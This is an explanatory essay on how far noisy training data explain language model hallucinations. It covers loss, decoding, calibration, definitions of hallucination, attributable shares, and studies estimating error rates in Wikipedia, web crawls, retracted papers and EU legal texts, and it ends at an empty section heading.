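# How much of language model hallucination is explained by noisy training data

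## Hallucination, noisy data and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their answers are fluent and often right, but some contain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. A common explanation is that developers train the models on enormous collections of web pages, books and articles that contain errors, and the models reproduce those errors. Text containing such errors is called *noisy training data*. The term also covers statements that are out of date, contradict one another, or mislead because they have lost their context, such as a joke copied without the page that marked it as one.

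One example shows why the explanation is hard to check. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test from May 2025 in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. When asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles, all wrong, and dated the work to 2002, 2005 and 2007 instead of 2001.

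What went wrong? A reader might offer any of these explanations:

1. The data were wrong. Some page gave a false date for Kalai, or mixed him up with a namesake, and the model reproduced it.
2. The fact was rare. His birthday appears once in the training text, or never, and no pattern in the rest of the text allows anyone to infer it.
3. The model had stored the fact and failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of a model that can answer where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but cannot answer which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.
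4. The sampling was unlucky. Chatbots usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so a false date can come up even when the true one is more probable.
5. Guessing paid. Tests of language models mostly give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", and developers tune their models to do well on tests.

Several of these causes can operate at once, and they need different fixes. Removing every false page from the corpus would not address rare facts, failed recall, unlucky sampling or the reward for guessing.

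Non-specialists give a similar list of causes. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) put the question to 63 senior computer engineering students, and 52 answered. Most attributed hallucination to the way models generate text, while others mentioned problems with the training data or badly written prompts. Some thought that the model searches an internal database and invents an answer when it finds nothing, which is a misconception about how the models work.

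### How a model learns from text

Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks that may be whole words or fragments. The name DEEPSEEK, in capitals, splits into D, EEP, SEE and K. This splitting can contribute to mistakes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the name contains, its answer was 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate reasoning, goes through the letters one at a time and reliably gets such counts right. The difference can be explained without assuming that the training data contained false statements about the letter D.

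A language model assigns a probability to every token that could follow a given text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", where an illustrative model gives the next word as "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with a new set of probabilities. It answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the token "Charles" should get a high probability, and once "Charles" has been added, so should "Darwin". The program never looks anything up. Whatever the model stores about Darwin is in its weights, the numerical settings inside the network that make those tokens probable in that place.

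Pretraining sets the weights. The training program takes a text from the corpus, has the network compute probabilities for the next token, compares them with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights so that this token becomes a little more probable. It repeats this across the whole corpus. The quantity that the adjustments push down is the *cross-entropy loss*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat p(x)]$$

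Here $x$ is a piece of text drawn from the training distribution $p$, $\hat p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that text, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. If the text in the example continues with "all", the loss for that token is $-\ln 0.44$, or about 0.82, and if it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. The loss is 0 for a token that the model gave probability 1.

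In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) list the training objective among the causes of hallucination because it favours the most probable token and has no explicit penalty for factual errors.

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text. That is not quite what users want from an assistant, so developers put the model through *post-training*. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe the two usual stages in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on pairs of instructions and suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the training program adjusts the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. Because this later stage trains the language model for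 high scores, its probabilities need not match any body of text.

### Decoding, calibration and abstention

*Decoding* is the procedure that turns a trained model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after they have been adjusted by a *temperature* $T$. To make this adjustment, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. At $T = 2$ the probability of "that" in the textbook example rises from 8% to about 15%, while "all" falls from 44% to 35%. At $T = 0.5$ "all" rises to 58% and "that" falls to 2%.

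The surveys seem to disagree about whether high or low temperatures are riskier. Huang and colleagues warn about high temperatures, which flatten the distribution and make improbable tokens more likely to be sampled. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, warn about greedy decoding and low temperatures. In their example, "doctor" is slightly more probable in a biography than the correct "lawyer", so the decoder picks "doctor" and everything after it builds on the mistake. Both warnings can be right, because a low temperature helps when the true answer has the highest probability and hurts when a false one does. Anyone who attributes an error to sampling therefore needs to specify which answer was most probable.

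Whether the probabilities can be trusted depends on their *calibration*. The standard illustration, which Kalai and colleagues take from a 1982 paper by Dawid, is a weather forecaster. She is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for her 10% days and her 80% days. Similarly, a language model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct.

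Pretraining pushes towards calibration, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could reduce its loss by rescaling them. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model was well calibrated, and note that post-trained models may become less so. A weather forecaster checks her forecasts against the weather, but pretraining checks the model's probabilities against text, which is an equivalent test only as far as the text is true.

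A model can also be calibrated without any information about the particular case. A forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated. Similarly, a model with no information about somebody's birthday could give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which fairly reflects the training text. But a date sampled from that distribution would be wrong 364 times out of 365.

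A model can avoid hallucinating by *abstaining*, which means answering "I don't know", asking for more context, or otherwise declining to assert anything. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for and got three different wrong answers. A reliable human assistant would have asked what the question was about. How often a model abstains depends on the probability it gives to "I don't know", which post-training can change considerably, and on the decoding method. Sampling will sometimes produce those words even when a specific answer is more probable, whereas greedy decoding produces them only if each of their tokens is the most probable at its position.

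### Label noise

The idea that bad data make bad models is much older than chatbots, and it is clearest in classification. Suppose a developer trains a program to tell dogs from cats, using ten thousand photographs labelled by people. If careless annotators label five hundred of the dogs "cat", those errors are label noise. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a noisy sample as one whose observed label differs from its true label, and mentions annotation errors and subjective judgement as sources. It distinguishes this from noise in the input, such as altered pixels in a picture, which it describes as usually less harmful.

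Next-token prediction is a classification problem of the same form. The input is the text so far, the classes are the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the label is whichever token comes next in the document. No annotator is needed, which makes it practical to train on so much text, but it also means that nobody has checked the labels. If a web page credits the light bulb to Thomas Edison alone, then "Edison" is the label for that position. The loss is computed the same way for this label as for any other, even though Edison improved the bulb and did not invent it by himself.

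Suppose a hundred pages give the year a bridge opened, and seventy repeat the same wrong year while thirty have the right one. A model that gives the wrong year a probability of 0.7 and the right year 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 on that token. A model that gives the right year 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01 has an average loss of 3.23. Pretraining therefore favours the model that matches the pages over the one that is nearly always right about the bridge. If the seventy wrong pages had all named different years, the loss would be lowest with a probability of 0.3 on the right year and 0.01 on each of the others, making the right year the most probable.

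The analogy with dogs and cats is good but not perfect, because a photograph of a dog has one correct label, while most positions in a text have many acceptable continuations. For example, "the" is no more false than "all" after "So long and thanks for". Only some tokens carry a factual claim, and only those can be factually wrong. Whether they are wrong also depends on context. The sentence "Many people wrongly believe that the light bulb was the work of Edison alone" is true, but without its first five words it is false, even though the label "Edison" is the same. So nobody can measure the amount of label noise in a corpus by comparing tokens with an answer key.

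### Who holds which view

Several surveys identify training data as a major cause of hallucination. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) calls the quality of training data "a primary source of hallucinations". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes flawed, incomplete or noisy data as a significant contributor to incorrect answers. Huang and colleagues make the strongest claim, calling the data "the principal contributors". The recurring mechanism in this literature is the *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that a model gives because people often write it. The usual example is the light bulb, which both Huang and colleagues and Alansari and Luqman use.

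Huang and colleagues use "data" broadly, however. The category includes misinformation and social bias, but also facts that the corpus rarely mentions, events after the corpus was complete, copyrighted works that it leaves out, and poor examples in post-training. A corpus with no false sentences could still have most of these defects. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, separates the causes more sharply into missing knowledge, contradictory or noisy data, and modelling error. It also defines hallucination more narrowly, excluding any answer that some part of the training data supports, so a falsehood copied faithfully from that data does not count.

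Kalai and colleagues assume a training corpus with no errors and argue that pretraining on it would still produce a model that makes errors, especially about facts like birthdays. They also list "garbage in, garbage out" as a cause, accept that models replicate errors from their training text, and expect real corpora to give higher error rates than their idealised one. In their 2026 *Nature* paper, they grant that falsehoods in the data can cause hallucinations but describe the phenomenon as "not purely garbage-in garbage-out". Their theory addresses how much error would remain without noise and does not formally treat how much the noise adds.

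Researchers who blame recall think that the surveys and the theorists both pay too much attention to what the corpus contains. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and concluded that the best models store nearly all of them, so many errors that others had attributed to missing knowledge are failures to retrieve stored facts. Models may be especially good at storing facts from Wikipedia, since developers are likely to give it priority in their training data. The result does not necessarily apply to more obscure facts, such as a private person's birthday.

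Some researchers also blame post-training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, call it "a primary driver" of confident errors. They compared five pairs of base and post-trained models and found that the post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers at a probability of 0.95 or more. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to judge their models, which favour guessing over admitting ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of that work, adds that evaluations help hallucinations persist through the incentives they set, but do not directly cause them.

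Two claims thus use the word "primary", one about data quality and the other about post-training. They are compatible because *The Alignment Paradox* makes its claim about high-confidence errors. A base model that gives a false answer with a probability of 0.4 has still hallucinated, and the corpus may well be the cause.

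## Stating the question so that it has a numerical answer

To replace "primary" with a percentage, we have to decide what to count and what to compare it with. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem about remedies in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, asking what has gone down by 40% if a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". The answer depends on the definition of hallucination, and so does the share that noisy training data explain.

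### Competing definitions

Every test of hallucination assumes some reference for what is true and a rule for cases where two sources conflict. In an example from Liu, Gangal and colleagues, a model reads a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge might not, because it is true.

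The share of hallucinations that noisy data explain depends on whether the training corpus can serve as the reference. *HalluLens* allows this, so an answer that any part of the training data supports is not a hallucination. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and a user asks it in December 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. If it names the Tokyo games of 2021, the answer is false, because Paris hosted the games in 2024, but it is not a hallucination in this sense. Neither is the bridge's wrong opening year, which seventy pages repeat. It follows from this definition, without any experiment, that noisy data explain almost no hallucinations. They can still cause some, because contradictory pages can lead a model to an answer that none of them contains.

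This definition is useful in practice because it separates problems that need different fixes. Abstaining when unsure prevents unsupported answers but adds no knowledge, while correcting an outdated answer requires new information, so *HalluLens* recommends tracking the two problems separately. But applying the definition requires knowing what the training corpus contains, which most developers do not publish. To get around this, *HalluLens* draws its questions from Wikipedia and assumes that most advanced models have trained on it.

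Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. Under that definition, the wrong year for the bridge counts, and noisy data can explain it. They mention the rival definition and observe that their lower bound on errors holds under both, because they assume a corpus with no false statements, and such a corpus cannot support a false answer. The two definitions disagree about false answers only when the corpus is noisy, so measuring the effect of noise requires the broader definition, which counts any plausible falsehood.

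*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* isolates a narrower class, *confabulations*, which are answers both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The paper distinguishes these from errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a common misconception. This distinction is useful for detecting errors, but it does not cleanly separate noisy data from other causes. Suppose that, because of the seventy false pages, a model gives the bridge's wrong year a probability of 0.7 and the right year 0.3. With greedy decoding, it is consistently wrong. When it samples at a temperature of 1, it switches between the two years, so its error looks arbitrary even though it comes from noisy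 data.

### Provenance share and attributable share

With plausible falsehoods as the thing to count, there are still two ways to assign some of them to noisy data. The *provenance share* is the fraction of a model's false answers that match a false or misleading statement in its training data. The *attributable share* is the fraction that would disappear if developers retrained the model without the noise:

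$$\text{attributable share} = \frac{H_{\text{actual}} - H_{\text{clean}}}{H_{\text{actual}}}$$

Here $H$ is the rate of false answers, measured on the same questions for the actual model and for one trained on a clean corpus.

The provenance share is easier to measure because it needs only a search and no retraining, but a match does not establish a cause. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of finding the training passages behind a model's factual answers. Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, while a method based on the model's gradients, which indicate how each passage would adjust its weights, was better at finding those that change the model's prediction. Some of the passages that changed the prediction only reinforced general expectations, such as which names are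 common. The two kinds of passage overlapped more as models grew, so the gap may be smaller for today's largest systems.

The attributable share can also be larger than the provenance share. If many pages apply the same false rule of arithmetic, a model may apply it to new numbers and produce errors that no page contains. A search would find no source for these errors, but removing the false pages would eliminate them.

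Epidemiologists have long used the same formula, which they call the *population attributable fraction*. They subtract the risk of a disease among people without some exposure from the overall risk, then divide by the overall risk. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) argues that the result means little until someone specifies how the exposure would be removed. For example, reducing obesity through diet and exercise would affect mortality differently from reducing it through liposuction.

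She also warns that a broad definition of the exposure inflates the fraction. If being over 15 counts as a risk factor for breast cancer, it accounts for 100% of cases, but the figure is uninformative. The broad category of "data" in the survey by Huang, Yu and colleagues carries a milder form of the same risk.

### An invented example

A corpus can be cleaned by deleting its false statements or by replacing them with true ones, and the two methods give different results. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 correctly and 300 falsely. If 60 of the 300 false answers match a false sentence in its training data, the provenance share is 20%.

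| What the developers do | False answers left | Share removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 300 | – |
| Delete the false sentences and retrain | 270 | 10% |
| Correct the false sentences and retrain | 240 | 20% |
| Teach the original model to abstain when unsure | 90 | 70% |

Deleting the false sentences fixes only half of the 60 errors. For the other half, the corpus has no true source, so the model has nothing to learn the answer from and guesses wrongly. Correcting the false sentences supplies the missing facts and fixes all 60.

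Both figures are attributable shares, but for different interventions. Deletion comes closer to measuring the harm that the false sentences did, while correction also includes the benefit of adding true ones. To separate these effects, the developers could train another model on the original corpus with the true sentences added and the false ones left in.

Deletion needs a control too, because it makes the corpus smaller. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports one for image classifiers. Retraining without the examples flagged as mislabelled raised accuracy by an average of 11.6 percentage points across 22 noisy settings. Removing the same number of random examples left accuracy within two points of its original level, so the gain in that case came from removing errors.

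Deleting suspect data can also make a model worse. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) studies classifiers that predict which apps will disappear from Google's store. None of its deletions improved the score, which was 0.7927, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deleting one group of suspect apps lowered the score by 0.0232 because it also removed useful information. Reversing suspect labels barely changed the score, partly because those labels covered fewer than 1% of the apps. A real correction would also fall short of the hypothetical one, because relabelling often misses errors and can introduce new ones, as *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes.

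### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

Correcting the corpus removes 20% of the invented model's errors, and abstention removes 70%. These percentages can't be added to conclude that 10% remain for everything else, because the two remedies may fix the same errors. If the model had low confidence in all 60 answers that came from false sentences, abstention already removes them, and using both remedies leaves 90 false answers. If it had high confidence in all 60, as it might for a widespread misconception, abstention removes none of them, and using both leaves 30.

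Suppose a third remedy, letting the original model reason before answering, would fix 120 of the 300 errors, or 40%. The three shares then add up to 130%, which is possible because one error can have several causes and removing any one of them may prevent it. A model might give the wrong year for the bridge because most pages do, because it failed to retrieve the right one, and because its developers never taught it to say "I don't know".

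According to Levine, this is the usual result when epidemiologists calculate fractions for one exposure at a time. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* explains that it happens because each estimate changes one risk factor and leaves the others as they are. For deaths from oesophageal cancer, *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* reports 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high body mass index and 7.3% for chewing tobacco, a total of 115.8%. The paper then divides the deaths again so that the total is 100%, with 41.9% for the five factors acting separately, about 33% for their interactions and the rest for other causes. This division depends on several assumptions, and Levine agrees with the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who considered such divisions meaningless when several causes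 act together.

For language models, at least, researchers can test combinations of remedies. Five remedies, each switched on or off, give 32 versions of a model. Testing all 32 is feasible for small models but far too expensive for large ones.

Because the causes of hallucination overlap, evidence for another cause is only weak evidence against noisy data. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) write that the deeper reason for factual hallucination lies "not in noisy or polluted data, but in the pretraining paradigm itself". They blame imbalance in the corpus. If it mentions Brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as Brand B's blue ones, the model may associate shoes with red whatever the brand. Their method trains the model further to lower the probability of the false answers it is most likely to give and raise that of the true ones. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA,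 a test with many questions about little-known subjects, from 13% to 38%. This is good evidence that the method works, but it would presumably also correct errors learned from false pages, so the result cannot show how many of the original errors came from those pages.

### Counting the false answers

The result also depends on how $H$ is defined. If $H$ is the number of false answers divided by the number of questions, a model that always says "I don't know" has a perfect score. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela et al., 2025) averages its hallucination score over only the prompts that a model answers. In the invented example, suppose the abstaining model declines 300 questions, including 90 that it would have answered correctly. Then 90 of its remaining 700 answers are false, or about 13%, and the share of hallucination that abstention removes falls from 70% to 57%.

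Graders make mistakes as well. In a test described in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), an automatic judge flagged hallucinations in 52.9% of 138 answers in which two human annotators had found none. The judge flagged 23.2% after another model cut each answer down to its core. If a judge wrongly flagged 23.2% of the correct answers in the invented example, it would count about 462 false answers for the original model and 416 for the one trained on the corrected corpus. The attributable share would then appear to be 10% instead of 20%.

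An answer key can also contain the same errors as the corpus. According to the study of Google Play apps, its training and test sets came from the same collection process, so cleaning one leaves the errors in the other. A language model trained on corrected text could likewise lose points for giving the right answer.

### Measurements that could supply the numbers

Measuring this directly would require training a full-size model twice, once on the actual corpus and once on a corrected one, and asking both the same questions. Chang and colleagues consider even the usual shortcut, retraining without selected examples, impractical at this scale because a single pretraining run is already expensive. Researchers therefore have to combine several partial measurements.

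Counting false statements in the training data measures how noisy it is. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of facts in the English Wikipedia contradict something else there. The rate of falsehood could be higher or lower, because one side of a contradiction may be true and the count misses errors that nothing contradicts. The estimate also doesn't measure how often a model repeats the errors. Tracing a model's false answers to training documents partly fills that gap by giving the provenance share, the fraction of false answers that appear in those documents, but it doesn't show that the documents caused the answers.

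Experiments that train small models on known amounts of error establish causes if they measure the right thing. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), models of up to about 3 billion parameters train on mathematical problems that appear with both correct and incorrect solutions. A common test checks whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one false alternative. Suppose half the solutions are correct and the rest are split evenly among $N$ false ones. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each false one $0.5/N$. It passes the test whenever $N$ is at least 2, but half the answers it samples are wrong. The paper therefore adds up the probabilities of all the false solutions. How far such results apply to much larger models and messier text is a separate question.

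Theory can set an upper limit on the share of hallucination attributable to noise. If a model trained on error-free data would still have an error rate of at least $L$, that share cannot exceed $1 - L/H_{\text{actual}}$. Kalai and colleagues expect that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model will hallucinate on at least 20% of them. If such a model gets 30% wrong, noise can account for at most a third of its errors on birthdays. This limit holds only if cleaning the data does not add mentions of the rare facts, and it does not apply to other kinds of question.

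The remaining measurements concern the rival causes. Calderon and colleagues ask ten questions about each fact, which can show that a model stores a fact it fails to recall, but not whether a popular false answer interfered with recall. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues ask the base and post-trained versions of each model the same 22,267 questions. Both versions share a pretraining corpus, so noise in that corpus cannot by itself explain the difference between them. But the paper's main figure covers only high-confidence errors, which post-training could increase without changing the total number of false answers.

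## Finding and classifying the false statements in a training corpus

Developers filter web pages before training on them, but the filters do not usually check whether a page is true. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes one such filter, which favours educational pages, and warns that it may still keep misinformation. The system in *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) grades pages for "technical correctness", but this grade combines factual and syntactic correctness, so it cannot be used to count false statements.

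People cannot check a whole training corpus by hand. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a filtered web corpus of 582 million documents. Annotators in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* took an average of 6.5 minutes to check one fact, even with software that found the evidence for them. At that speed, checking one fact per document would take one person more than 30,000 working years. Researchers instead check a sample, search for statements that contradict one another, or count how often a topic appears in unvetted sources.

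### Fact-checking a sample

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 documents from their web data and had a language model check each one for factual errors. It classed 31.4% as uncheckable, a category for opinions, private diaries and texts about obscure people. It found no error in 66.7% and an error in 1.8%, which is 2.6% of the checkable documents. This appears to be the closest published figure to an error rate for a web crawl, but it counts documents rather than statements, so a page with one wrong date counts the same as a page that is entirely made up. The pages had also passed quality filters, and the unfiltered web may have more errors. The model's instructions included no outside evidence, so it had to rely on what it had learned from similar text.

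Language models are not very good at finding false statements. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) altered names, numbers, dates and other words in Japanese newspaper articles and asked models to find the alterations without looking anything up. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 52%, though newer models may do better. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms.

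Official corrections pose a different problem, because both the wrong and the corrected versions come from an authoritative source. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, took 59 passages of law that the EU had published with a serious error and later corrected, and showed five models both versions side by side. The models picked the corrected version 53% of the time, barely above chance. When each version carried its date and a label saying which one was the correction, the four larger models were right 99 to 100% of the time. A person who checks the wrong version against the law as first published will also miss the error, because the first publication contains it.

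People can adjust for a judge's mistakes by checking some of its verdicts. For example, if the judge flags 2% of both a large sample and a random subset of it, and people find errors in 5% of the subset, they add three percentage points to the judge's figure for the full sample. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a more refined method on a benchmark of news headlines. The method needed 616 human labels to estimate the share of misinformation to within an interval ten percentage points wide. (The true share was 55% in the benchmark, not in news generally.) That interval is much too wide for measuring an error rate near 2%. With simple random sampling, estimating such a rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 checks, or more than 300 hours of work at 6.5 minutes each.

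People can fully check only small collections. For *SMOL* (2025), a translation dataset, three raters assessed each of 584 machine-written documents and agreed closely.

### Searching for contradictions

When two statements contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so a contradiction can reveal an error to somebody who does not know the truth. For example, Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 1902, which would make him 34.

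Semnani and colleagues built a system called CLAIRE to look for such conflicts in a copy of the English Wikipedia from 1 November 2024. It checks *atomic facts*, short statements that each make a single claim. For each fact, CLAIRE searches for passages that might conflict with it and uses the results to choose its next search, for up to ten steps. During the search, it can also request an explanation of a technical term or a note that distinguishes people with the same name. It then scores the fact from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a conflict is more likely.

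The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen atomic facts. It flagged 44, and human reviewers confirmed 23 of these, giving the estimate of 3.3%. With 99% confidence, the rate is between 1.6% and 5.0%, or roughly 38 to 122 million facts in the whole encyclopedia. The estimate is a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss conflicts. CLAIRE also raises false alarms about rounded numbers, figures from different years, and beliefs that an article attributes to someone.

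Semnani and colleagues collected 331 confirmed conflicts from Wikipedia's more important articles to study what kinds occur. More than half were numerical, and 23% of the total were off by a single unit, often a year. Another 10.6% came from different definitions of the same term, where both statements may be defensible.

Getting from a contradiction rate to an error rate takes two more numbers. Let $c$ be the share of facts that something else in the corpus contradicts, $f$ the share of those facts that are false, and $u$ the share of uncontradicted facts that are false. Then

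$$\text{error rate} = cf + (1-c)\,u$$

If every conflict pairs one true statement with one false one, $f$ is 0.5, and with $c = 0.033$ the first term is about 1.7%. That term would be smaller if one wrong date conflicted with nine correct ones, since all ten would count as contradicted. The second term is unknown because a search for contradictions cannot measure $u$, the share of uncontradicted facts that are false. These false facts include every misconception on which all the articles agree. The total error rate is 2.6% if $u$ is 1%, and 6.5% if $u$ is 5%.

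These figures also cast doubt on the low rate for web pages. If each checkable document in the sample from Yang and colleagues made 20 factual claims, and each faulty document contained one false claim, only 0.13% of the claims would be false. Contradictions alone suggest that Wikipedia's rate is more than ten times as high. The web is unlikely to be that much more accurate than Wikipedia, so the judge probably missed many errors.

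### Counting mentions in unvetted sources

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* measures how exposed a training corpus is to falsehoods, not how many it contains. It uses the Pile, a public training corpus that combines 22 collections of text. The researchers classed 15 as "stable", mostly because somebody reviews or moderates their content, and seven as "vulnerable", because people can upload falsehoods with little to stop them. The vulnerable ones include GitHub, YouTube subtitles and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The researchers then counted medical terms in each collection. Most were in PubMed's papers and abstracts, which are stable, but Common Crawl also contributed a significant number.

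This method takes little effort and shows where false medical claims could enter a corpus, but not how many did, because most claims about a disease on an unvetted page may be right and vetted text can be wrong. For example, the stable collections include Project Gutenberg's books, all published before 1919, and their medical advice may be badly out of date.

### Outdated facts and machine-written text

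Peer-reviewed papers can be unreliable too. Gracia searched peS2o, a corpus of scientific papers, for 38,422 retracted papers and found about 12,200 of them. For 79% of those, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. Not all of these papers are false. About 27% of the retraction notices cite errors or unreliable results, while some of the others cite plagiarism or duplicate publication in papers whose findings may still be correct.

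Corrections to laws also fail to reach training data. Of 2,082 corrections to EU acts that Gracia could test in a legal training dataset, 1,989 (95.5%) were missing, so the dataset still had the erroneous text. One French text gives the minimum period for keeping certain records as one year instead of two. In a random sample of 100 such errors, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. At least 124 of 1,764 errors (7.0%) had also spread to pages in FineWeb-2, a general web corpus, and most of those pages were not on EU sites. Claude did nearly all the reading and classifying, and a law student reviewed only a few examples.

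These percentages measure how often a correction fails to reach a corpus or an error spreads. They do not measure what share of all the statements in a corpus is out of date, and no one seems to have published an estimate of that.

There is also no good estimate of how much false information machine-written pages have added to the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the sites most central to the web's network of links and 27.5% on the least central. But these figures measure authorship rather than accuracy, and they include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot only lightly edited.

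Error rates for machine-written text vary widely. The judge used by Yang and colleagues found errors in 1.8% of web documents. The same judge found errors in 15.1% of documents written by a small model that had 10 billion tokens of web text to work from, and in 8.7% when the model had 50 billion. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), 11 of 40 synthetic training answers (27.5%, with a confidence interval from 16% to 43%) contained a clear error. Multiplying any of these rates by 24% would not give a figure for the web, because the models and the writing tasks are too different.

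### What the chance of an error depends on

What a model learns from false statements depends on their pattern as well as their number. *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (Frénay and Verleysen, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of noise by what makes an error likely. In its notation, $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the true class, and $E$ equals 1 if the label is wrong. For a factual sentence, $X$ is the text before the fact and $Y$ is the true answer.

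Noise is *completely at random* if the chance of an error, $P(E=1)$, is the same for every input and every true answer. For example, a scanner would produce this kind of noise if it misread one digit in a thousand, regardless of the digit or the book. Most typing errors are close to completely random in this sense.

Noise *at random* depends on the true class, so the chance of an error is $P(E=1 \mid Y)$. The name is confusing and is adapted from the statistics of missing data. Frénay and Verleysen give the example of a medical study in which patients with a disease have a biopsy but healthy people have a cheaper, less accurate test, which makes errors more likely among the healthy. In text, an example is confusion between characters that sound the same, which accounted for 23 of the 234 Japanese newspaper corrections that Iwamoto and colleagues classified. Two family names in the corrections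 are both pronounced Honda but written with different characters, and a writer converting the sound into characters can pick the wrong one. Such names are more likely to be misprinted than names with only one spelling, whatever the article is about.

When noise is *not at random*, the chance of an error depends on the individual case and is written $P(E=1 \mid X, Y)$. For example, a writer who knows that the Australian parliament meets in Canberra may still give the country's capital as Sydney. The correct answer is Canberra both times, but the mistake is more likely in one context than the other. Common misconceptions are noise of this kind, and so are stale facts, because a page's chance of being out of date depends on its age and on whether its subject changes. Frénay and Verleysen also expect this kind of noise where experts have seen few similar cases, which for text would mean obscure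 subjects.

Fiction and satire are harder to classify. A sentence in a novel that gives Sherlock Holmes an address in Baker Street is not an error, and it becomes noise only when a model learns it as a claim about the real world. Whether that happens depends on the genre, which is part of the context, so case-dependent noise is the best fit.

In *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, Frénay and Kabán (2014) considered it unclear which of the three kinds of label noise is most realistic. In text, context nearly always has some influence, so the first two are probably best treated as approximations.

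### Random and systematic error

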